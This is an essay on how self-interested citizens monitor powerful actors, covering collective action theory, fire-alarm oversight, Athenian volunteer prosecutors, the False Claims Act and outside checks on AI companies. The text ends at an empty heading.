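# Can self-interested citizens keep watch on powerful actors? Evidence from public monitoring and its use on AI developers

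## Why the powerful can go unwatched when everyone has a small stake

In public monitoring, the people a powerful organization affects keep watch on it themselves, alongside officials or in their place. They notice an overcharge, a polluted river or a broken promise, and then complain, sue, vote or call a reporter. Governments have relied on this kind of help since ancient Athens, and in 2025 and 2026 residents, authors, families and campaign groups tried it on the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Ordinary people are useful monitors because they are already on the spot and the state does not have to pay them a salary, but each of them may have too little at stake to bother.

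Suppose a company wrongly adds $2 to the bills of a million customers, who together lose $2 million. One complaint would get everyone's money back, but making it costs $500 in time, postage and advice. The customers as a group would recover $4,000 for every dollar spent, but whoever complained would be $498 worse off. So nobody complains and the company keeps the money, even if every customer has noticed the charge and resents it.

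Customers could pool the cost, but each has little reason to contribute. If 500 customers each put in a dollar, each would get $2 back. But a customer who keeps the dollar also gets the $2 if enough others pay, and if too few others pay, a contributed dollar is wasted. One customer's dollar makes a difference only if exactly 499 others pay, which is unlikely. Somebody also has to find the 500 contributors, write to them and manage the money, which costs much more than $2.

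Economists call this a collective action problem, in which the members of a group would gain if they acted, but each does better by leaving the work to others. A customer who waits for someone else to complain is free riding, or enjoying a benefit that others worked to produce. The customers' $2 million is a diffuse stake, large in total but spread so thinly that no one has much reason to act on it.

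### Olson on large groups

The standard account of this problem is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson, an American economist, argued that in a large group "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless they have some reason to act besides the common interest. Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would organize to pursue it. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist known for her studies of communities that cooperate, notes that Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

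Olson argues that as a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, each contribution makes less difference to the result, and bringing people together gets harder. In the billing example, the size of the share is decisive. If the same $2 million had come from ten customers, each would have lost $200,000, and any of them would have paid $500 to recover it without consulting the other nine.

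Olson allowed for exceptions, and most practical devices for public monitoring rely on at least one of them. The first is a member with a large stake. If a single business among the million customers has lost $5,000, it will complain for its own sake, and the other 999,999 will get their refunds without doing anything. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small, but it helps monitoring, because everyone benefits when one person or a small group has enough at stake to act alone. The second exception is a selective reward, which only contributors receive. A bounty is one example, since the person who exposes the wrong collects a share of the money recovered. A class action, one lawsuit that decides the similar claims of many people, works in a related way by giving a lawyer a fee worth pursuing. The third exception is compulsion, such as taxation, which makes people pay for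 an inspector they would never fund voluntarily.

"Zero contribution" is too strong as a description of how people behave. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, a review of research on how legal order arises, cite experiments in which people punish bad conduct even when doing so costs them money. Among a million customers, ten will complain even if only one in 100,000 is willing to spend $500 over $2 on principle. A grievance, meaning a loss or wrong that a person believes they have suffered, can also matter more to that person than its value in money. Olson's argument is still the starting point because it identifies the cases in which a monitoring system has to depend on unusual people, which a designer who wants reliable complaints would rather avoid.

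People have to know there is something to complain about before they can complain, and getting that information is also a collective action problem. Anthony Downs, another American economist, had described this problem for voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). One vote almost never decides an election. If the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to a voter, and the voter has one chance in a million of casting the deciding ballot, then working out which candidate is better is worth a tenth of a cent. A sensible voter will learn only what takes no effort, or what is enjoyable or useful for other reasons. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) makes the same point in terms of free riding. Informed voters supply oversight to everyone, so the uninformed can rely on them, and too few people may end up informed.

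Direct losses partly solve this problem, because people learn of them in the course of daily life. The customer does not have to study the company's accounts to find the $2 charge, because it is printed on the bill. Monitoring based on self-interest may therefore catch things that a disinterested voter would miss. It is much less likely to catch harm that the person affected cannot see or that has not happened yet.

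### When one report is enough

In the billing example, no single customer would gain enough to make complaining worthwhile. Often, though, one person has enough at stake to justify acting alone. A neighbor who smells gas can easily call the utility, and would much rather do so than risk an explosion. But everyone else on the street can call too, and each may assume that someone already has.

*Volunteer's Dilemma*, by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985), models this situation as a game with n people. If at least one person reports the problem, everyone receives a benefit b. Whoever reports loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody reports, nobody receives anything. Each person does best to report if no one else will and to stay silent if someone else will, so neither action is always best. Diekmann connected the result to what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had called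 diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to hold back from helping when others are present.

How often does the report get made? Take the case in which the n people are alike, cannot talk to one another and behave in the same way. They cannot all report for certain, since each would then prefer to stop, and they cannot all stay silent for certain, since each would then prefer to start. Each must therefore leave it partly to chance, and will do so only if the two actions are equally good on average. Write q for the probability that any one person stays silent. Reporting gives b − c for sure. Silence gives b unless all the other n − 1 people are silent as well, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so its average value is b × (1 − q^(n−1)). Setting the two equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n people stay silent is q multiplied by itself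 n times:

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

Suppose that a report costs a fifth of what it is worth to each person, so that c/b = 0.2.

| People affected | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that somebody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% |
| 10 | 16% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00016% | 80% |

Each person becomes far less likely to act as the group grows. The chance that somebody acts falls too, but most of the fall comes early. As the group gets larger, the exponent n/(n−1) approaches 1, so the chance that nobody acts levels off at c/b, here 20%. Going from ten people to a million lowers the chance that somebody acts by only about three percentage points.

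The ratio of cost to benefit matters far more than group size. In a very large group, the chance that somebody reports is 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of reporting and b is each person's benefit. If the cost is half the benefit, the chance is 50%, and if it is nine-tenths, the chance is 10%. Once the cost exceeds the benefit, there is no dilemma, because staying silent is best for each person whatever the others do. For the $2 customers, the cost is 250 times the benefit, so a thousand of them would be as silent as a million. Large numbers alone therefore don't prevent monitoring, but it fails when no single person's benefit covers the cost of acting.

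Large groups do better in laboratory experiments than the formula predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of various sizes. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but rounds in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew, contrary to the theory. They explain this by some randomness in people's choices, which makes a larger group more likely to include someone who volunteers by chance. *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), an experiment with groups of 3 to about 100 people who played only once, found that a high cost discouraged volunteers only in the smallest groups, and that individuals' willingness to volunteer did not steadily rise or fall with group size. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke also cite empirical and theoretical work in which larger groups do better.

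These findings are encouraging, but in the game one volunteer is always enough and is certain to succeed. A person who reports a company to a regulator usually doesn't know how many others have complained or whether the regulator will read the complaint.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

Research on the US Congress offered a more hopeful view of small stakes. By the early 1980s, critics often said that Congress created federal agencies and then neglected to supervise them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that these critics had looked only for police-patrol oversight, in which officials inspect on their own initiative. Congress did plenty of fire-alarm oversight, in which officials wait for affected people to complain and then investigate, and McCubbins and Schwartz thought it had good reason to.

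Legislators have reason to prefer alarms to patrols because alarms take less of their time and are more likely to win them votes. On patrol, a legislator spends hours on agencies that turn out to be behaving well. Worse, McCubbins later explained in *Abdication or Delegation?*, a patrol may uncover faults that no constituent minds, and a legislator gains nothing by correcting those. An alarm comes from someone who does mind and may be grateful. The legislator also doesn't need to master the agency's technical work, only to learn enough to judge whether the agency is serving the legislator's interests. McCubbins interprets the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 as helping such alarms work. It requires US agencies to announce that they are considering a new policy, take comments from interested parties and respond to the evidence, so people with something to lose hear of a decision in time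 to call their representative.

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold applied the argument to elections. As Cameron and Gordon describe his work, a challenger has a strong incentive to search an incumbent's voting record for something to use against them. Incumbents know this and vote with care, so even citizens who pay no attention exert some control. If that is right, free riding by most citizens does limited damage, because a few alert people are enough to keep officials cautious.

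An alarm has to be believable, but people who complain out of self-interest have a motive to exaggerate. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, built a model of when a legislator can learn from such a person. An agency has proposed a policy, and the legislator does not know whether it is better or worse, by her own standards, than the existing one. An informed outsider tells her "better" or "worse", and may be lying. With some probability, a third party then reveals the truth, and a liar faces a penalty. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate for herself before she accepts or rejects the proposal.

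Four things help the legislator decide whether to believe an alarm. The first is a penalty for lying, which matters in proportion to the chance of exposure. If the penalty is $10,000 and the chance of exposure is one in ten, a lie costs $1,000 on average, so she can rule out lies that would gain the speaker less than that, but not bigger ones. Second, it helps if someone with inside knowledge has visibly spent a lot to act, since people seldom do that unless they expect the result to be worth the expense. Third, it helps if the speaker has similar preferences, because a person who wants what she wants has little reason to mislead her. The fourth is the prospect of verification, which Lupia and McCubbins suggest rival informants can provide, because each would like to catch the other lying. Except in a few extreme cases, none of the four is essential. If all of them are missing, she learns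 nothing from the alarm, and if investigating for herself is also too expensive, she has in effect given her power away.

Under the condition about costly action, the $500 that deters the million customers from complaining would also make a complaint credible, because few people would spend $500 on a whim. If a reformer lowers that cost, more customers will complain, but the reformer will need another way to identify the serious complaints.

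Self-interest also biases which errors people raise alarms about. Cameron and Gordon draw on work by the economist Canice Prendergast, who studied agencies that hand out benefits. Clients protest when an agency wrongly refuses them but keep quiet when it wrongly pays them, much as students contest low grades and never high ones. An overseer who hears only complaints will therefore miss the wrongful payments. Cameron and Gordon also describe a model of appeals courts, by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec, in which a judge with extreme views dissents so often that the higher court stops listening. For elections, Cameron and Gordon conclude that a challenger's alarm can inform voters very well, provided that voters can check it with almost no effort. Without trusted sources that verify such claims, an incumbent can dismiss any of them as fake.

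McCubbins says that members of Congress face no political penalty when a diffuse group fails to take part in an agency's proceedings, because a group that stays silent there is unlikely to become a force at the polls. Fire alarms are therefore a sensible arrangement for legislators, but it is not obvious that they are sensible for the $2 customers. Procedure can also widen the gap between groups with large and small stakes. McCubbins describes how Congress originally required the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates dangerous goods, to contract with outside groups to write its rules. This cost more than the commission's budget for the whole process, so the only groups that came forward were those with the most at stake, which were willing to bear the cost themselves.

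In some places, few people are in a position to raise an alarm. Seifter (2018) compared US state agencies with federal ones and found the state agencies less transparent on the whole, with a shrinking press to report on them and fewer watchdog groups (organizations that monitor powerful actors without having suffered a particular loss themselves). Alarms also need someone to respond to them. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists knew a good deal about the rules that let people raise alarms and far less about when an individual legislator decides to step in. Congress may also do more of its own monitoring than the theory suggests. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that it oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Fire alarms seem to work best as a supplement to officials' own monitoring.

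### Agreeing on what counts as an abuse

In the example so far, the customers agree that the $2 charge was wrong. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that reaching such agreement is a large part of the problem. A ruler can usually survive the anger of one group, so each group will resist only if it expects others to join in. The ruler can exploit this by abusing one group and sharing the proceeds with another, which then has a reason not to regard it as abuse. Officials respect limits when doing so is in their own interest, which depends on whether they expect citizens to react together. One of Weingast's cases is the Glorious Revolution in seventeenth-century England, after which a written declaration listed the royal acts that all political factions should treat as a breach.

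Free riding and failed coordination are different problems that need different solutions. A free rider knows that the conduct is wrong and hopes someone else will deal with it. People who fail to coordinate might each be willing to act, but they disagree about what counts as wrong or don't know what others count as wrong. Hadfield and Weingast argue that enforcement by ordinary people needs a shared scheme that classifies conduct as punishable or not, and a recognized person or body to state those classifications. They also argue that the scheme must be clear, stable, open and general for people to rely on it. A published rule against unlisted charges, for example, helps customers agree on what to punish before any of them opens a bill. A new technology may have no such rule, and equally alarmed people can want quite different things done.

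### Contesting the decisions of AI companies

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, published in the journal *Internet Policy Review* in 2024, the legal scholars Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor of Queensland University of Technology ask what the public would need in order to challenge AI companies. They observe that these companies like to consult the public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, and Meta has held citizens' assemblies. But the company picks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor want arrangements that let outsiders dispute a company's decisions and that oblige somebody to respond. They propose three conditions.

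People must be able to organize. Existing procedures for appealing automated decisions or content rulings mostly handle individual complaints. Lawsuits on behalf of many people face demands to show a concrete injury and prove each person's damages, and lawyers have little reason to take a case when the likely damages are low. This is Olson's problem again, and the law makes acting together even harder. Cohen and Suzor also point out that easier access to the courts is not enough by itself, because judges need a legal limit to enforce. Outsiders therefore also need a part in setting those limits.

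Power must also be divided, so that people have somewhere to take a complaint. Cohen and Suzor have in mind many partly independent checks inside and outside the company, such as auditors, safety staff with a professional duty to report wrongdoing, and large customers who can write conditions into contracts. Such checks are hard to keep independent, and they do little if the company can ignore or abolish them. Most members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company failed to consult them about plans for drones armed with Tasers, and Google dissolved an AI ethics board after its employees objected to some of the members.

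Finally, people need information that does not come from the company. Cohen and Suzor suggest auditors who sell the company no other services, public databases where anyone can report an incident, and a right to request documents from the company, as citizens can from governments. These measures would reduce the effort needed to notice problems, which was Downs's concern, and would supply the verification that Lupia and McCubbins's legislator depends on.

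Cohen and Suzor present their article as a conceptual sketch, and it does not test whether companies behave better where the conditions hold. Its most useful evidence comes from government. Under a scheme known as robodebt, the Australian government used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom did not owe it. Recipients complained to the department and campaigned on social media, and a whistleblower prompted the first press coverage. Class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and a royal commission followed. The recipients had concentrated stakes and a clear grievance, yet it still took all of those channels to expose the scheme's errors and its illegality.

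### The monitoring chain

Public monitoring can break down in several places, and a case that looks like a success at one point may have failed at another. Five steps, together called the monitoring chain, make it possible to compare cases as different as an Athenian prosecution and a complaint about an AI developer:

1. Someone notices the conduct.
2. Someone traces it to the actor responsible.
3. Someone finds it worthwhile to act, whether for money, out of grievance or on principle.
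4. The complaint reaches a body with the power to respond. For a court this often depends on standing, the legal right to bring a case, which usually requires a loss of one's own.
5. The response changes the abuse itself, and does more than compensate the person who complained.

If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all of them would succeed only about one time in three. Fixing one step can also make the next less likely to succeed. In the example of the $2 charge, the process fails at the third step. Suppose a regulator introduces an online form that cuts the cost of a complaint from $500 to $1. By the formula for the volunteer's dilemma, there is now an even chance that at least one of the million customers will fill it in. But a complaint that cost a dollar carries little weight, and the regulator may just arrange for that customer to get $2 back, leaving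 the charge on the other 999,999 bills.

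## Athens: prosecution by any citizen who wished

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens had no police to investigate crimes and no district attorneys to take them to court. According to Brewminate's *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, magistrates and jurors were amateurs, and nearly everyone at a trial except the accused had volunteered to be there. The city occasionally elected prosecutors for an important case. Otherwise it relied on *ho boulomenos*, "whoever wishes". By the middle of the fifth century, as Scafuro notes in *Law and Politics in the Fourth Century*, a volunteer could prosecute on behalf of one victim or of the whole community. Other Greek cities also allowed volunteers to prosecute. Rubinstein's *Volunteer Prosecutors in the Greek World* draws on more than eighty mentions of them in inscriptions from outside Athens.

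### Suits, audits and impeachments

Under Athenian law, only the injured party could bring a private suit, but any qualified person could bring a public one (Todd 2003, glossary entry *(ho) boulomenos*). That normally meant any citizen who still had his civic rights, which excluded women, slaves and most foreign residents.

People rarely used this freedom to help one another. In theory, a stranger could prosecute a man who had beaten someone else's slave or cheated an orphan. Kucharski (2012), in *Vindictive Prosecution in Classical Athens*, finds almost no evidence of such altruism and thinks that victims mostly brought these cases themselves. Most known public suits concerned wrongs to the whole city, which had no particular victim who could bring the case.

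Officials also faced an audit when they left office. Auditors chosen by lot checked each man's accounts and brought him before a court, where a herald asked whether anyone wished to accuse him. For a few days afterwards, any citizen could hand in a written complaint about other misconduct. The audit combined police-patrol oversight with fire-alarm oversight. The auditors checked the accounts whether or not anyone had complained, but left most other abuses for citizens to report.

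Impeachment could begin before an official's term ended. A citizen could denounce a general or politician to the Council, which prepared the city's business, or to the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, for offences such as treason and taking bribes. An inscription of 410/9 BC, discussed by Edwin Carawan, a historian of Greek law, barred the Council from passing a death sentence without a verdict of the people. Kucharski finds only two penalties in known impeachments, fines and death. In the 360s, accusers put the celebrated general Chabrias on trial for his life after Athens lost the border town of Oropus, but the jury acquitted him.

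### Demosthenes against Meidias

In 348 BC a wealthy Athenian named Meidias punched the politician Demosthenes in front of the theater crowd at the city's main drama festival. Demosthenes had volunteered to pay for his tribe's chorus and was there in that official role. In *Against Meidias*, the speech he wrote for the prosecution, Demosthenes also accuses Meidias of breaking into a goldsmith's shop to destroy the chorus's robes and crowns, corrupting its trainer and bribing the judges of the contest.

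Demosthenes could have brought private suits against Meidias for assault and damage and kept whatever he won. Instead he complained to the Assembly, which condemned Meidias by a show of hands. That vote carried no penalty, so Demosthenes prepared to prosecute him before a jury. Any fine in a public case would go to the city, and Demosthenes cites this as evidence of his good faith.

But he describes the personal quarrel openly and at length. When he was a young man about to sue the guardians who had taken his inheritance, Meidias and his brother burst into his house and tried a legal maneuver that would have let the brothers drop the suit. He paid 2,000 drachmas to get rid of them. Later he sued Meidias for slander and won because Meidias failed to appear, but after eight years of excuses and delays he still hadn't collected. Meidias also took revenge on Strato, the arbitrator in the slander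 case, by getting him struck off the roll and stripped of his civic rights.

Demosthenes says that nobody had stopped Meidias earlier because some victims were afraid of his money and his gang, some tried to get redress and failed, and others settled. He expects Meidias to ask why these people never sued, and he lists the usual excuses: no time, no taste for public business, no money, no skill at speaking. Similar obstacles keep the $2 customers from acting. Demosthenes, who describes himself as neither friendless nor exactly poor, could prosecute despite them.

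Demosthenes tells the jury that the people who settled with Meidias obtained satisfaction for themselves but none for the laws. He gives the example of a judge who took money to drop his complaint after a man struck him. His remark applies to most of the cases in this field. Such settlements satisfy the victim but leave the offender free to offend again, so the process stops before the fifth step in the monitoring chain.

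Demosthenes may have done the same thing. In a speech of 330 BC, his rival Aeschines accused him of dropping his case against Meidias for 3,000 drachmas. Historians disagree about whether Demosthenes delivered the speech he wrote for it, *Against Meidias*. If Aeschines was right, Demosthenes' grievance led him to prosecute, but Meidias was still able to buy him off. Any other citizen could have taken up the case, though there is no sign that anyone did.

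### Enemies and meddlers

Athenian prosecutors often declared a personal feud with the defendant, which modern readers may expect a prosecutor to play down. Of the 31 public prosecution speeches that survive in substantial form, Kucharski counts eleven in which the speaker admits personal enmity, five in which he denies it and fifteen that don't mention it explicitly. Kucharski then sets aside speeches about wrongs to the speaker himself, speeches by appointed prosecutors and a few other special cases. In the 17 that remain, the speaker openly declares enmity in eight and denies or omits it in nine, which suggests that declaring it was common but not required.

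A personal quarrel with the defendant was useful to a prosecutor because a man without one had to explain why he was bringing the case. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wealth*, an informer claims to be a patriot who protects the laws. Another character asks how he can be a good citizen if he makes enemies over things that don't concern him. The joke works even if the informer's charges are true. In a real prosecution of grain dealers, the speaker tells the jurors that people had said the jury would take any accuser in the case for a troublemaker, even if it was sure the dealers were guilty. He says he had no choice but to prosecute, because he had earlier opposed executing the dealers without trial and gossips had concluded that he was in league with them.

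Edward Harris, a historian of Athenian law, thinks other scholars have overstated the role of enmity. He argues in *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law* (1999) that the courts existed to punish breaches of the law, and that speakers who admitted a quarrel took care to show that their case also served the public. They did, but this is compatible with Kucharski's evidence, because an enemy still had to prove an offence, and speakers distinguished anger at a serious injury from mere spite. Diodorus, whom the politician Androtion had accused of killing his own father, told a jury that he had seen a chance to help the city and take revenge at the same time.

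Enmity could also improve the search for wrongdoing, the first step in the monitoring chain. Epichares told a jury that he had researched his father's enemy Theocrines extensively until he found a good case. A disinterested citizen would seldom go to that trouble. A rival's lawsuit can be a check on a powerful organization today for much the same reason. But enemies look hardest at the people they already hate, so an official who harms the public without making a personal enemy may get little attention.

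The case of Leocrates is an example of prosecution without a feud. After Philip of Macedon defeated Athens in 338 BC, Leocrates sailed away with his mistress and belongings, told the people of Rhodes that Athens had fallen, and then lived in Megara for more than five years. When he came home, Lycurgus, a statesman who had managed the city's finances, prosecuted him for treason. In *Against Leocrates*, Lycurgus denies hating the defendant. He says that a just citizen does not prosecute a man over a private quarrel when the man has done the city no harm, and that he regards those who break the city's laws as his personal enemies.

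Lycurgus complains that the public regards anyone who risks unpopularity for the common good as a meddler, even though the laws and the jury can do nothing without an accuser. Few other speakers were willing to rely on public spirit alone, and Kucharski cites a suggestion that Lycurgus's high standing helped protect him from suspicion. Even so, he used the language of enmity, but presented the enmity as the whole community's rather than one man's. Aeschines reports that the jury split evenly, and a tie meant acquittal.

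### Fines, rewards and sycophants

Most public cases had no court fee, whereas each side in a private suit worth more than 1,000 drachmas paid 30 drachmas, and the loser reimbursed the winner. But a prosecutor in a public case who won less than a fifth of the votes, or who failed to follow through, owed 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages for a skilled workman. He also lost the right to bring public prosecutions. Harris argues again in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases* (2019) that this ban covered all public cases, while the historian Mogens Hansen thinks it covered only cases of the same type.

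A prosecutor before a jury of 501 needed 101 votes to avoid a fine of 1,000 drachmas. One who won 200 votes lost the case but paid no fine, so the penalty discouraged hopeless cases more than doubtful ones. It worked a little like the penalty for lying in Lupia and McCubbins's model, since a man willing to risk the fine probably believed he could persuade a fair number of jurors. But the jury's vote was an imperfect test of honesty, because a citizen who correctly suspected a popular general but had no witnesses risked the same fine as a liar.

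The penalty could be severe. An ancient biography of Aeschines, available in the Perseus online library, reports that he won less than a fifth of the votes when he prosecuted Ctesiphon for proposing honors for Demosthenes. He went into exile on Rhodes rather than pay the fine. Impeachment, however, seems to have carried no penalty for failed prosecutors until the late 330s. For most of this period, then, a citizen could bring some of the most serious charges against generals and politicians with less risk than in an ordinary public case.

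A few procedures paid the prosecutor. He kept half the fine in one used for trade offences, and could receive three-quarters of what the city recovered in another used against people holding property owed to the state. The US False Claims Act also pays informers a share. Athenians distrusted people who prosecuted for money, and prosecutors sometimes gave up the reward to look respectable. When Apollodorus, a banker's son, prosecuted Nicostratus over property, he told the jury that he was no sycophant but a wronged man seeking revenge, and he left the reward to the city.

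In Athens, "sycophant" was an insult for someone who abused the right to prosecute, by accusing people for pay, inventing charges or demanding money to drop a case. It came to mean a flatterer only later. Epichares told a jury that Theocrines had demanded 1,000 drachmas to drop a prosecution of Epichares' father, who could not pay. The court then fined the father ten talents (60,000 drachmas), and he lost his civic rights as a state debtor. If dropping the case brought a 1,000-drachma fine, the bribe would have earned Theocrines nothing, so either he expected to escape the fine or Epichares embellished the story.

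Prosecutors who withdrew public cases may have escaped punishment easily. Hansen counted at least fifteen who went unpunished and four whom the city punished. Harris replies that several of the fifteen cases were not withdrawals. One is the prosecution of Socrates, which went to trial. The dispute matters because an accuser who can withdraw without punishment has an easy way to extort money.

Historians also disagree about how common sycophants were. Robin Osborne doubts that they existed as a profession. As Kucharski reports his argument, few procedures offered rewards, references to blackmail are rare, and the label mainly described people who brought baseless cases. Osborne also argues that democracy needed citizens who were ready to prosecute, even if their opponents called them sycophants. David Harvey considers money central, pointing to hired accusations, rewards and blackmail, and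 takes the ancient complaints more seriously. Matthew Christ, like Osborne, doubts that there were professional sycophants, and studies the sycophant as a stereotype that Athenians used in arguing about good citizenship.

Much of the evidence comes from defendants and comic playwrights, so Osborne and Christ have good reason to doubt that a class of professional blackmailers existed. Guilty rich men had as much reason as innocent ones to call their accusers sycophants. But abuse was not necessarily rare, because a private deal to drop a case would leave little evidence if both sides kept quiet.

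### Machiavelli on accusation and slander

In his *Discourses on Livy* (1531, book 1, chapters 7 and 8), the Florentine political writer Niccolò Machiavelli uses examples from Rome and Florence to argue that a republic needs a formal way to accuse powerful citizens. Fear of accusation restrains them, and a trial gives public anger a lawful outlet. When the Roman aristocrat Coriolanus proposed using a grain shortage to weaken the common people, Machiavelli says, a crowd would have killed him if the people's representatives had not summoned him to trial. He argues that the killing would have led to revenge and then to factions. He also wants many judges, because a small panel tends to favor the few.

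Slander, unlike an accusation, requires no witnesses or proof. Machiavelli's example is Manlius Capitolinus, who told the Roman people that leading citizens had stolen public treasure. An official with emergency powers ordered him to say who had it and jailed him when he refused. Machiavelli advised letting people accuse any citizen without fear, and then punishing slanderers harshly, since they had a proper place to bring their charges.

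The feud between Demosthenes and Meidias includes both. Demosthenes says that Meidias went around the marketplace blaming him for a murder, then offered the victim's relatives money to name Demosthenes in their case. Yet Meidias did not object when Demosthenes later performed sacrifices for the city and led a sacred embassy, and Demosthenes treats this silence as proof that Meidias had no evidence. The Athenian fine makes Machiavelli's advice harder to follow. It deterred reckless accusers, but it also gave anyone with a plausible but weak case a reason to spread the story in the marketplace instead of going to court.

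### The limits of the surviving speeches

Almost everything known about these prosecutors' motives comes from speeches, usually from only one side. Speakers had to persuade hundreds of jurors, so the speeches are good evidence of which motives an audience would accept, but much weaker evidence of why anyone prosecuted or whether the charges were true. The 31 public prosecution speeches cover about eighty years, and Kucharski doubts that they are representative. Modern catalogues of Athenian trials include more than sixty cases in which even the main prosecutor's name is unknown.

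Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a small number of bribery trials could mean that officials were honest, that nobody noticed the bribes, or that victims were too frightened to speak. Demosthenes argues that the threat of prosecution restrains most people, but he also describes a man who kept abusing others for years because nobody had punished him. To separate these explanations, historians would need an independent count of offences or records from a comparable city without volunteer prosecutors, but no such evidence survives.

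## The US False Claims Act: paying people to report fraud

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, during the Civil War, to recover money from suppliers who were cheating the Union army. The government had too few officials to check every supplier, so the act let any private person sue a dishonest contractor on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jacob Howard, called this "setting a rogue to catch a rogue". Athens had paid some of its volunteer prosecutors in much the same way.

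Most of the money recovered under the act now comes from companies that overcharge federal health programs. If a hospital takes $10 million too much from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, each taxpayer loses only a few cents. The act lets one person who knows about the fraud claim a share of what the government recovers.

### How a private person sues for the government

Lawyers call these cases qui tam suits, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. The person who sues is called the relator and is often a current or former employee of the company. She files her complaint in federal court under seal, so the company does not learn of it, and gives the government a copy with her evidence. The government has 60 days to investigate, but courts often extend this, sometimes by years.

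The Justice Department then decides whether to join. If it does, its lawyers run the case and the relator takes a secondary role. If it declines, she may pursue the case alone. A company found liable owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator receives 15% to 25% of the money if the government joined and 25% to 30% if it did not, because she did the work and bore the risk herself.

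A relator who planned the fraud may get a smaller reward, and one criminally convicted for it gets nothing. The tax authorities' separate reward program is more forgiving. It paid the banker Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million even though he had gone to prison for his part in the wrongdoing (Nyreröd and Spagnolo 2021, *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*).

The act also has rules meant to avoid paying for information the government already has. Under the first-to-file rule, once someone has sued, nobody else can bring a related suit on the same facts while the first is pending. Another rule bars suits over allegations already public, for example in a news report or a federal audit, unless the relator is an "original source" with her own knowledge. Congress had seen the need for such a limit by 1943. That year, the Supreme Court let a relator proceed even though the government said he had copied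 his complaint from a criminal indictment.

The relator never fully controls the case. She can make the government look at her evidence, but she can't force it to punish a company. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia Research Group, which ran some of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and she sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government first declined to join the suit, then intervened to end it, arguing that her claims had no merit, conflicted with federal health policy and would be a heavy burden to litigate. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. Judge Willett (2026) wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that private citizens may litigate such claims but that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

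### What an informer can expect to gain

Suppose a billing manager discovers a $10 million Medicare fraud. The Act triples the damages to $30 million, and her 20% share would be $6 million. If she has a 10% chance of success, her expected reward is $600,000.

She has to weigh that against her costs. If her lawyer takes 40% of any reward instead of charging by the hour, her expected share is $360,000. If she earns $100,000 a year and thinks suing will cost her four years' pay, she is $40,000 worse off on average and has a 90% chance of losing the pay and getting nothing. With a 20% chance of success, she would come out $320,000 ahead on average. Without a bounty, she would lose $400,000 whether or not the suit succeeded.

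Even these figures may overstate her likely reward, because many cases settle for less than triple damages. However, the company must pay her legal fees if she wins, and if it fires her for suing, she can claim her job back with double back pay. If she continues without the government and loses, she owes the company's legal fees only if the court finds her claim clearly frivolous or malicious. This rule is more lenient than the Athenian one, which fined prosecutors who won few votes.

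The reward grows with the size of the fraud, but the damage to the whistleblower's career may not. For a $1 million fraud, the expected reward before the lawyer's cut is only $60,000, so the act gives people much more reason to report large frauds than small ones.

### Cases filed and money recovered

Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. Settlements and judgments under the act also reached a record, about $6.9 billion, though most of that money came from suits filed in earlier years.

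| Type of case, year to September 2025 | Settlements and judgments | Paid to relators |
|---|---|---|
| Relator sued and the government joined | $3.05 billion | $286 million |
| Relator sued and the government declined | $2.29 billion | $44 million |
| No relator | $1.55 billion | None |

Relators who proceed alone should get at least 25%, so the $44 million looks far too small. It is low because the department counts a judgment when a court enters it but pays relators out of money it has collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments still on appeal, such as $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Relators won that verdict after the government declined to join them. The legal news service Law360 reported in August 2025 that the Justice Department had told the appeals court that the trial judge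 made multiple errors.

The previous year is a better guide to what relators usually receive. They got 17% of the $2.32 billion brought in by cases that the government joined, and 28% of the $312 million from cases that it declined to join.

Since October 1986, when Congress strengthened the act, relators have filed 18,253 suits and won about $61 billion for the government, 87% of it in cases that the government joined. The government presumably joins the stronger cases, and its lawyers and investigators then strengthen them further, so these totals don't measure the value of its help. More filings also don't necessarily bring in more money. Suits outside health care and defense rose from 324 in 2023 to 798 in 2025, but health care, with 458 suits filed in 2025, still produced $4.5 billion of the $5.3 billion recovered in relators' cases that year.

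### Who exposes corporate fraud

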